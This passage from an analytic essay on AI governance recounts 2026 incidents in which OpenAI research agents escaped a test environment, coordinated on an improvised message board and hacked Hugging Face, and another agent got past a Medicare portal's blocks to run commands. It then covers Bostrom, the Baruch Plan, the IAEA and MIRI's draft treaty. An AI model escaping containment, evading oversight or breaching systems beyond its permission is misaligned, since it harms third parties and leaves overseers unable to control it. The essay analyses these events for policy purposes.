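If each of the five abilities works in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all five work together in about 33% of cases (0.8^5). If enforcement works in only 10% of cases, that share falls to about 4%, and perfecting the other four would raise it only to 10%. A country with excellent scientists may therefore prevent little of the harm from a dangerous capability if its enforcement is weak.

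### Collingridge's dilemma

Even an institution with all five abilities faces the problem Winner noticed, that people can change a technology most easily when they know least about it. The British scholar David Collingridge examined this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time people know a technology's effects, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could easily have planned for fewer cars, but nobody there had seen smog from cars or a ring road. By 1970 people had seen both, but many homes, shops and jobs were in places that only a car could reach.

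Collingridge advised decision-makers to assume they would make mistakes, since he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He told them to prefer options whose mistakes show up quickly, cost little and can be reversed. Large nuclear power stations do badly by this standard because each takes years to build and ties up a lot of money before anyone learns whether it was a good idea.

One advantage of AI systems is that a company that keeps a model on its own computers can withdraw it in an afternoon, which no utility can do with a reactor. But withdrawal becomes impossible once the company publishes the model, and disruptive once hospitals and banks have dismissed the people who used to do its work. Reversibility also has a political drawback, since the arrangement that is easiest to reverse is one in which a single company can cut off everyone's access.

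Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what it has already done. In July 2026, OpenAI decided to shut down an internal research model that had attacked another company. Staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving that family of models, then found another copy and shut it down on 29 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 19 July, before the shutdown, a different model found key material left over from the first model's break-ins and used it to regain administrator access. Withdrawing the first model would not have removed that material. OpenAI had never released either model, and both ran on its own machines.

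### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to find material that would help them pass the test. Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's report. Because OpenAI had an interest in looking competent, the report is more reliable where it admits failures than where it offers reassurance.

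OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside a store of software packages. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the hacking test and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the package store had crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

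The agents got back on the internet by another route within two days of the rebuilt store coming online. The next discovery came from outside OpenAI, when Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an attack by autonomous AI agents. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes with some amazement that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI's responders to stop the tests. The next day they compared stolen credentials with Hugging Face and realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.

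Hugging Face could replace its keys and fix its flaws, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. A regulator with the power to order a halt would first have had to learn about OpenAI's internal test.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) fairly describes these events as missed warnings. OpenAI detected the trouble repeatedly, but its staff did not understand it. On 27 June they knew that agents were using a message board and probing the network, and they treated this as part of the test. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) as much as of security. Security staff looking for an intruder may not recognise one when it is an agent their own colleagues started.

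As Collingridge predicted, the delay made the problem harder to fix. In June, stopping one test would have been easy, but the responders didn't know why it mattered. By late July they knew, and OpenAI had to rebuild a cluster of servers, remove the package store from its research environment and stop all training of the model. The model had also trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available, so leaving them in place may have helped teach it the behaviour.

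### The Medicare portal

The second incident did much less damage but reveals more about governments. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from a health institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The portal blocked some of its requests, so the agent found a way to make the server run its commands without a password. It read parts of internal files, listed others and left a small test file behind. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

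OpenAI told the government about the intrusion on 10 September, 83 days after it happened on 19 June, Canberra time. Early reports used a time zone where it was still 18 June, and counting from that date gives 84 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Date in Canberra | Event | Days since the intrusion |
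|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
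| 24 September | The Prime Minister announces it | 97 |

As far as the documents show, nobody knew about the break-in for the first 54 days. The government's own systems had not detected it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why. OpenAI found it only by reviewing billions of past agent runs. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company started looking for such behaviour after the attack on Hugging Face, which was much more conspicuous. Without that attack, the break-in might still be unknown.

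For the next 29 days, OpenAI had information that the government did not have. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before the company emailed the government. OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 in the morning to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at the agency saw it in a daily sweep of the inbox. The information then took nine days to get from one government agency to the Prime Minister's office.

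Australia also had little to enforce. *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report from Computertrends, explains that companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, says the agent broke no current law, though no court has tested that claim. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government, which could have reported one, called the incident minor.

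### What money and law could mend

An institution has a shortage when it lacks something that a government or company can supply, such as staff, equipment or legal powers. It has a structural gap when it would fail even with all of these, because of how it works or its position relative to what it governs. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the same failure would happen again with a generous budget and a cooperative parliament.

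Judged this way, both incidents mainly show shortages that can be repaired without a new theory of government. OpenAI's on-call staff had no clear threshold for stopping a test, and the company is now writing one and specifying who decides. It already had an automatic review system for its products but had not switched it on for the tests. When staff later ran that system on records of the attack, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. The Medicare portal was outdated, and CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that departments had to urgently review similar systems.

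The Australian government set out to find such shortages through a review. The *Terms of Reference*, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published on the day of the announcement, covered whether reporting duties, escalation, offences and penalties were adequate. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a regulator that can evaluate models independently and impose penalties. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists six duties the government is considering for companies, including safety controls throughout development and prompt notice of incidents.

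Australia has accepted 18 recommendations from an AI review, but its work on incident reporting is unfinished, despite what some headlines implied. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the reporting recommendation, which says only that the government should "consider" a mandatory, time-bound rule. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that no rule or start date exists yet. Legislation should follow in 2027. The government published the recommendations without the findings, so outsiders can't check whether the recommendations address the failures.

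A reporting rule would also have removed only part of the 83-day delay. If OpenAI learned of the intrusion on 12 August and had to report it within three days, the government would have heard after 57 days. For the first 54 days, OpenAI failed to detect the intrusion, and a reporting deadline cannot shorten that period. A strict duty to report what it finds might even lead a company to look less hard, which is a good reason for the planned protection from penalties for companies that report promptly.

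Three features of the incidents look more structural, and one is speed. On 19 July OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alarm, which is quick for people. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took control of an underlying server. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. The basis for his figures is unclear, but if the ten-hour figure is even roughly right, an agency that reads its inbox once a day is too slow. Night staff could read messages sooner, but they could not safely test and install a repair on hundreds of old systems before morning. Automatic repair would mean letting machines act before people had understood the problem.

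Another problem is that the evidence belonged to the developer. Only OpenAI could search its billions of records, so the government depended on the company to report its own misconduct. Laws can reduce this dependence by giving auditors or embedded evaluators access to the records, but only if they understand what they find.

The third is jurisdiction. The agent was an internal research model, so licensing the AI products sold in Australia would not have covered it. Australia can threaten penalties afterwards, and OpenAI has reason to care because it wants Australian customers, but a poorer country with fewer customers would have less leverage. A country acting alone cannot close this gap, though an agreement between countries might.

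The incidents are also a biased sample. People know about them because someone eventually caught them, and failures that people can catch are likely to be ones they can fix. So it is only weakly reassuring that no known incident has defeated every institution.

### Veitch on organised impunity

The Australian plan assumes that a parliament can fix a shortage of law by passing more laws. The legal theorist Scott Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that this assumption misjudges what law does, and that AI will make the problem worse.

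Veitch first claims that legal systems routinely let some people harm others without having to answer for it, and that this is how they normally operate. Until the 1990s, English law allowed a husband to rape his wife, yet hardly any lawyer doubted that England was under the rule of law. After the 2008 financial crisis, taxpayers paid for damage that banks had caused. AI companies enjoy similar protection. They can move between jurisdictions, trade secrecy keeps their systems from public view, and governments that buy those systems for surveillance have their own reasons for silence. Veitch calls this stage "venture legalism", by analogy with venture capital, because investors use the law to take large risks, keep the gains and leave the losses to others.

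The second claim is that AI extends this impunity by escaping legal categories. When a company copies novels to train a model, a court can ask whether the copying was legal. Veitch thinks it makes no sense to ask this about what an autonomous system then does by itself. The system isn't a legal person, has no intentions that a court could recognise and doesn't fear prison. He borrows the term "a-legality" from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl for conduct that the categories of legal and illegal don't fit. Applying modern law to such a system, he writes, is like reading a criminal statute to a horse. He expects dictators to do no better than democracies, because dictators can't frighten the system or rely on its loyalty.

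The first claim describes the Medicare case well, because OpenAI broke no reporting duty by staying silent for a month. The second is weaker, and the horse is a poor example for it, because legal systems have held owners responsible for their horses for thousands of years. In Roman law, the owner of an animal that did damage had to compensate the victim or hand over the animal, and no court had to work out what the animal intended. Australia is considering a broadly similar offence, which would punish a developer whose model did harm if the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Since 2011, Britain has had a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent bribery.

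Veitch considers a related objection, that law was eventually reformed to protect wives and could be reformed again. He replies that controlling AI would mean discarding property, individual legal personality and other foundations of the capitalist economy. But an offence of failing to prevent harm depends on these foundations, because the court needs a company it can name and assets it can seize.

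His argument is somewhat stronger where there is no such owner. Strangers may run a published model on stolen computers, and Veitch describes agents that operate on a blockchain and control their own money. Compensation also achieves little if the harm is larger than any company could pay for, or leaves nobody to collect. These cases are reasons to prevent ownerless systems and require safeguards in advance. They don't show that the law can no longer control a company with a known office, bank account and chief executive.

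### Gradual disempowerment

Veitch also says that AI investors are betting on a fall in the value of human labour. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues examine how such a fall could affect governments and other institutions. They start from the idea that large institutions serve people partly because of votes and laws, and partly because they need them. A state needs workers to pay taxes, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its decisions. Even a selfish ruler has some reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because a sick and ignorant population would leave him poor and weak.

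If AI systems do the work more cheaply, that reason weakens. In rich countries, about half of tax revenue comes from personal income taxes and social contributions, most of them paid on wages. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on a few AI companies would have to accommodate those companies, and might come to see its citizens as an expense. These effects could reinforce each other, because companies with political influence could use it to remove obstacles to replacing more workers.

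This process could happen without a plotter, unlike the coup that Davidson and his co-authors fear, and without an AI system that rebels. A ministry might automate one office at a time, with good reasons each time, until nobody in it could refuse an order. The resulting structural gap would be among the hardest to close. The state might still detect and understand what was happening to its citizens, but it would have less and less reason to correct the problem, and citizens would gradually lose the power to make it do so.

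History only partly supports this argument. States depended on the labour of serfs and slaves for centuries and treated them brutally, so being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom do no paid work, because pensioners vote and other voters care about them. Oil states are the nearest comparison, because their governments can live on oil revenue instead of their people's work. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship. If governments look after people mainly because they have votes and rights, they could continue to do so after people lose their economic value.

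Kulveit and colleagues can answer that they treat a state's need for its citizens as only one of several supports for citizens' rights, and that pensioners live among workers who could strike on their behalf. An oil state also needs police officers and clerks. No country has yet tried to preserve its citizens' rights while needing almost none of those citizens, so history can't settle the question. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, but its democratic institutions were well established before it struck oil in 1969. If that is why it stayed democratic, citizens who want a secure share of AI's income and firm control over their governments should get both while strikes still give them leverage.

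## Placing the power under one international authority

A national regulator has little power over systems that companies run abroad, as the Medicare intrusion showed, so some people conclude that one body should have authority over such systems in every country. That body could be a world government that polices every dangerous technology, or an inspectorate that enforces a single treaty, much as inspectors now keep count of uranium. Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for this kind of world government.

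### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than care. People cannot put a ball back, so if the urn contains a black one and they keep drawing, they will eventually draw it.

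Nuclear weapons could have been such a ball. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. A government could close the physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would guess why. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but it would never find them all. Extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy one city after another.

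Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present world order, which has three features:

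- States can't watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

In this condition, civilisation could be vulnerable in four ways.

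| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made of glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops people before they act |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to do enormous harm | Nuclear arsenals that a surprise attack could wipe out | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people gain by doing slight harm that adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
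| 0 | Even well-coordinated actors overlook a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

Bostrom also considers stopping technological development or changing people's motives. He thinks ending all invention would be a catastrophe in itself, though he favours holding back particularly dangerous lines of work. Changing motives achieves little where one malicious person is enough to destroy civilisation. By his rough estimate, halving the number of people willing to do so would reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5–10%. That leaves preventive policing and global governance as general remedies.

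He describes what the policing might look like. Everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and an officer reviews anything suspicious. If this cost $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of world output. The system would have to exist before the dangerous invention did, since there might be only hours of warning.

Bostrom does not recommend building a system of surveillance and global governance, and he does not judge whether its benefits outweigh its costs. He says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, although he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He also names many costs. For example, surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everybody, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that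 would reveal a better way to live.

The hypothesis supports different remedies for different AI capabilities. The race to superintelligence resembles Bostrom's variant of the Manhattan Project, in which physicists put the chance that the first nuclear test will ignite the atmosphere at 1% but fear that Germany will go ahead. An agreement among the few states and companies able to build such a system could remove that danger. As long as building one takes a large data centre, putting surveillance collars on eight billion people would add almost nothing. If a laptop were enough, the danger would become Type 1, and a government might have to watch private homes to prevent it. The case for a world police force therefore depends on how long frontier AI needs facilities that are hard to hide.

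The hypothesis also does not specify who should hold the new powers. Bostrom acknowledges that, in theory, a single superpower strong enough to impose order on everyone else would satisfy it. Anyone who objects to domination will see that outcome as another disaster to avoid.

### Whether the authority could become a permanent tyranny

Tyrannies have often ended because of other countries. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, and Soviet leaders could see that people in the West lived better. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government would last much longer because it would have no rivals and its subjects would have no freer societies to envy. In 1795, Immanuel Kant also feared a universal monarchy, but he expected it to collapse into anarchy because laws lose their force over great distances. Cameras and software make that collapse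 less likely by helping governments enforce laws from far away, and automated soldiers that never refuse an order would do the same.

Even a small yearly chance that the authority is captured matters if nobody can reverse the capture. If the chance were 0.5% a year, the total chance would be about 10% over twenty years and 39% over a century. Nobody knows the real figure, but an authority that exists for a limited time is much safer than a permanent one with the same powers.

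Like any limit on a dangerous power, the safeguards should still work if the holder decides to defy them. In Bostrom's surveillance system, software blurs intimate images, and both people and machines monitor the officers. This would restrain a corrupt officer but not the authority's leaders, who employ the human monitors. Another idea is to build the system but leave it switched off until an emergency. The leaders could still switch it on whenever they liked, and Bostrom quotes a warning that it would be hard to dismantle. A charter limiting the authority to preventing mass murder would not bind its leaders unless some other body could enforce it.

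Limits on what the authority physically has are more reliable. An inspectorate that can count computer chips but has no army and cannot read private messages would find it hard to become a government, whatever its director wanted. An expiry date also helps if member states keep their own forces, because the authority then needs their support to continue past that date.

The right to leave is a stronger protection, but a state that can leave to escape tyranny can also leave to build the forbidden system. An authority that can stop states from leaving for the second reason can usually stop them from leaving for the first, so any design has to accept more of one danger to reduce the other. The risk of tyranny from an inspectorate with one task seems small enough to accept if the catastrophe it guards against is at all likely. The risk from a world police force seems too large to accept, at least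 while superintelligence can be prevented without one.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments seriously discussed putting nuclear technology under an international authority just after the Second World War. In March 1946, a group of American officials and advisers led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a body that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. They doubted that inspection alone would work, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Under their plan, no country could own such a plant, so finding a nationally owned one would be enough to prove a violation.

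Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first and work out controls later. He also refused to give up the veto.

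Each side proposed a sequence of steps that left the other exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own work while America still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, America would have disarmed without being able to check that the Soviet Union had stopped. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not proceed without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

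Historians disagree about whether either side was sincere. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll within six weeks of Baruch's speech. But even sincere negotiators would have had to decide who gave up an advantage first. An agreement on AI would raise the same problem, since a freeze at present levels would leave China behind, while letting China catch up first would end America's lead.

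Plans to put air power under international control also failed. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on technology and international law, recounts that many proposals for a world air force would in effect have put one country's forces under an international flag. The UN Charter instead required states to make forces available to the Security Council under agreements they were to negotiate as soon as possible, but no state has ever concluded one. An AI authority would therefore probably have to rely on its members for force, which would make it less likely to become a tyranny but also less able to enforce its rules.

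### What the atomic agency can and cannot do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a more modest task. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept the agency's inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors measure nuclear material, seal containers, install cameras and take dust samples that show what a plant has handled. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb, which gives inspectors a definite quantity to look for.

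The agency is good at detecting and understanding what happens at sites a state has declared, but less good at finding undeclared activity. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly, and the agency learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Many states have since agreed to give inspectors wider access.

Enforcement is weaker still. The agency can't force its way into a country or impose a penalty. Its board can report a violation to the Security Council, where a veto can block action. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty also allows five states to keep nuclear weapons, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

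Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, wants a similar "trust but verify" regime to prevent superintelligence. In the online magazine Persuasion, he responds to doubts that great powers would cooperate. He points out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but fear of retaliation probably contributed more to that than inspectors did. The number of nuclear states is better evidence. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty by 1975, and today there are nine. The agency deserves only part of the credit, because American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb also kept the number down.

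### How AI differs from fissile material

António Guterres had already supported an AI body modelled on the IAEA in 2023, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The comparison is a good one in some respects. Miotti notes that a single company in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, a single Dutch company builds the machines needed to make them, and an American company, Nvidia, designs most of them. The largest data centres use as much power as a small city and show up on satellite images. In other respects AI is harder to control than uranium and plutonium, which are known as fissile materials because they can sustain a nuclear chain reaction:

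- *Copying.* If a thief takes plutonium, the store is short. If he copies a model's numbers, nothing is missing, and he can send them to another continent the same day.
- *Purpose.* Bomb-grade uranium has few civilian uses. The chips that could train a forbidden model also run lawful ones.
- *Quantity.* The amount of plutonium in a bomb is known and changes little. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, and the amount falls as methods improve.
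- *Ownership.* Governments ran the early bomb programmes and sold nothing. Private companies build frontier AI and make money from each model.
- *Behaviour.* Plutonium stays in its container until somebody moves it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left their test environment without permission.
- *Evidence.* After Hiroshima, no government doubted what an atomic bomb could do. Experts still disagree about whether superintelligence would be catastrophic.

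Chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. Inspectors could count them, but the count would become a worse measure of AI capability each year if developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

### A draft treaty in detail

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out its draft treaty. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI.

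The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A council of two can change the rules quickly as the field changes. But the two governments represent about a fifth of humanity, and China's doesn't answer to its people in free elections.

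#### Limits on training

The draft forbids training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the work and check that it uses only approved methods. Below 10^22, anyone may train a model freely.

The draft's upper limit on training computation is a tenth of the figure in the EU AI Act and the Sanders–Casar bill. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much computation as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting it too high might be an irreversible mistake. The drawback is that developers could not replace many of today's models with better ones.

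#### Chips and verification

So that inspectors can verify compliance with the treaty, the draft bars anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A small firm could keep a few in its office, but the owner of a cluster above the limit would have to move it to a site that inspectors can enter.

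Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections on demand. They would track new chips from the factory onward. At the monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. At first the inspectors would need continuous physical access, but tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips might later reduce the number of inspections.

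The limit of 16 chips makes it slow to break the upper threshold with an unmonitored cluster, but someone could still break the lower one quickly. An H100 working efficiently performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would need roughly two years to reach 10^24 operations, but only about a week to reach 10^22.

#### Research, violations and the end of the halt

The draft also forbids research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Kitcher's objection to legal bans on inquiry applies to this part of the draft.

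If a country broke the rules or developed superintelligence outside the agreement, members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then disrupt the project by other means, presumably including sabotage and, eventually, military force. Such threats might deter a small country, but they are hardly credible against the United States or China, and an attack on either could start the kind of war that the treaty is partly meant to prevent. The main restraint on those two would be the knowledge that if one resumed the race, the other would too.

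The halt would last until the danger had passed. Possible conditions for lifting it include a field of alignment research that has reliably solved its problems for years, broad agreement that its methods work, and a globally monitored project to build the next systems. As with the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, someone would have to decide when the conditions had been met.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but they consider the present course more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. To limit abuse of the tracking, they suggest international control, narrow powers and transparency. Control by two rival countries is a fairly good safeguard against a world tyranny, because each would do its own checking and would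 notice if the other took over the inspectorate. It would do much less to protect researchers from their own governments. Police in Beijing, for example, would have an internationally approved reason to question a computer scientist about her work.

### Better algorithms and hidden chips

The computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, matching a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years. Anyone could then train such a model without approval, using 16 chips for a week. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. If the research restrictions slowed progress so that the same computation achieved only 30% more each year, the drop from 10^24 to 10^22 would take nearly eighteen years.

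Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years' progress. A secret discovery of that size would give inspectors no warning. If such discoveries kept coming, ordinary home computers could eventually supply the computation needed. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their restrictions on research are partly a way to avoid the surveillance Bostrom describes.

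Their draft may already be somewhat out of date. It is meant to stop progress before AI can automate much of AI research, because after that point inspectors would also have to control how people use existing models. If METR is right about why Anthropic has sped up, that automation is already under way. A treaty that took effect in 2027 would then probably need rules about how laboratories use their existing models, and inspectors would have to see far more of what those models do.

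Hidden chips are the other weakness. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of chips that escape monitoring rather than their share of the total. If the world had ten million chips as powerful as an H100 and inspectors found 99% of them, the remaining 100,000 could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in a year, some 3,000 times the upper limit. With cooling, they would draw roughly 140 megawatts, which is hard to conceal in one place. Spreading them over many buildings would hide them better but slow the training of a single large model.

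A private company would struggle to hide a project of that size, but a great power could put one on a military base with its own power station, much as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme. Scher and colleagues think large secret AI facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but governments may build them as they grasp the strategic value of superintelligence. The stock of chips that inspectors would have to find also grows with each year of negotiation.

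### What governments have signed and what they have said

No government has adopted a treaty like MIRI's. The steps of 2026 were much smaller, and several of them exist only as spoken remarks.

| Date in 2026 | What was agreed or said | Form |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi agree to start a government dialogue on AI | Agreement between the leaders at a meeting in Beijing |
| 21 September | 22 countries declare that AI must stay under human control | Adopted declaration |
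| 25 September | The US and China will hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for incidents | White House fact sheet |
| 16 November | *Qiushi* warns that AI could threaten human survival | Article in a Party journal |
| November | Trump and Xi agree that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI | Spoken account by the US Treasury Secretary |
| 23 November | The Bridgetown summit calls for investment in AI capacity | Written call to action |
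| 23 November | Guterres asks for a multilateral framework within a year | Spoken request |

None of these is a signed treaty that limits what anyone may build. Xiao Qian (2026) points out in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that the American and Chinese governments had held no official talks on AI since May 2024. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, records that the two countries' leaders agreed in May to start a new dialogue.

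The incident channel announced in September is the most practical result so far. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some compare it to the Cold War hotline, but that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Like a reporting deadline, the channel can't help with an incident that nobody has noticed.

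The understanding on military decisions followed a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described it to CNBC, but VOA notes that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) found little more detail in China's short record of the meeting.

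The understanding, as Bessent described it, does not specify what human involvement requires. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved, but he may only be confirming what the machine chose. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed more narrowly that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that agreement in writing.

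#### China's warnings

NDTV's *Explained* traces Chinese officials' discussion of losing control of AI to a September 2024 safety framework, drawn up under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework covered the possibility that future AI could copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. In July 2026, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. China had its own warning in August, when a model from the Chinese company Moonshot got round the restrictions of a British government test.

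The November article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. According to jacquesthibs, it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject from such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

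Other official statements take a similar position. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a July commentary on the journal's website, accepts that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, but it rejects any refusal to develop AI and partly blames America's market-led approach for the attack on Hugging Face. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime.

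Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* says Beijing refuses to slow down because it wants to catch up with the United States first. Some engineers in Chinese laboratories think they are months or more behind, and they also regard the danger as distant. The Baruch Plan failed over the same problem, when the Soviet Union was behind and would not stop before catching up. A treaty might overcome this by offering China something in return, such as an end to American limits on chip exports, but ending those limits would give China more chips for inspectors to monitor.

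#### The United Nations and Bridgetown

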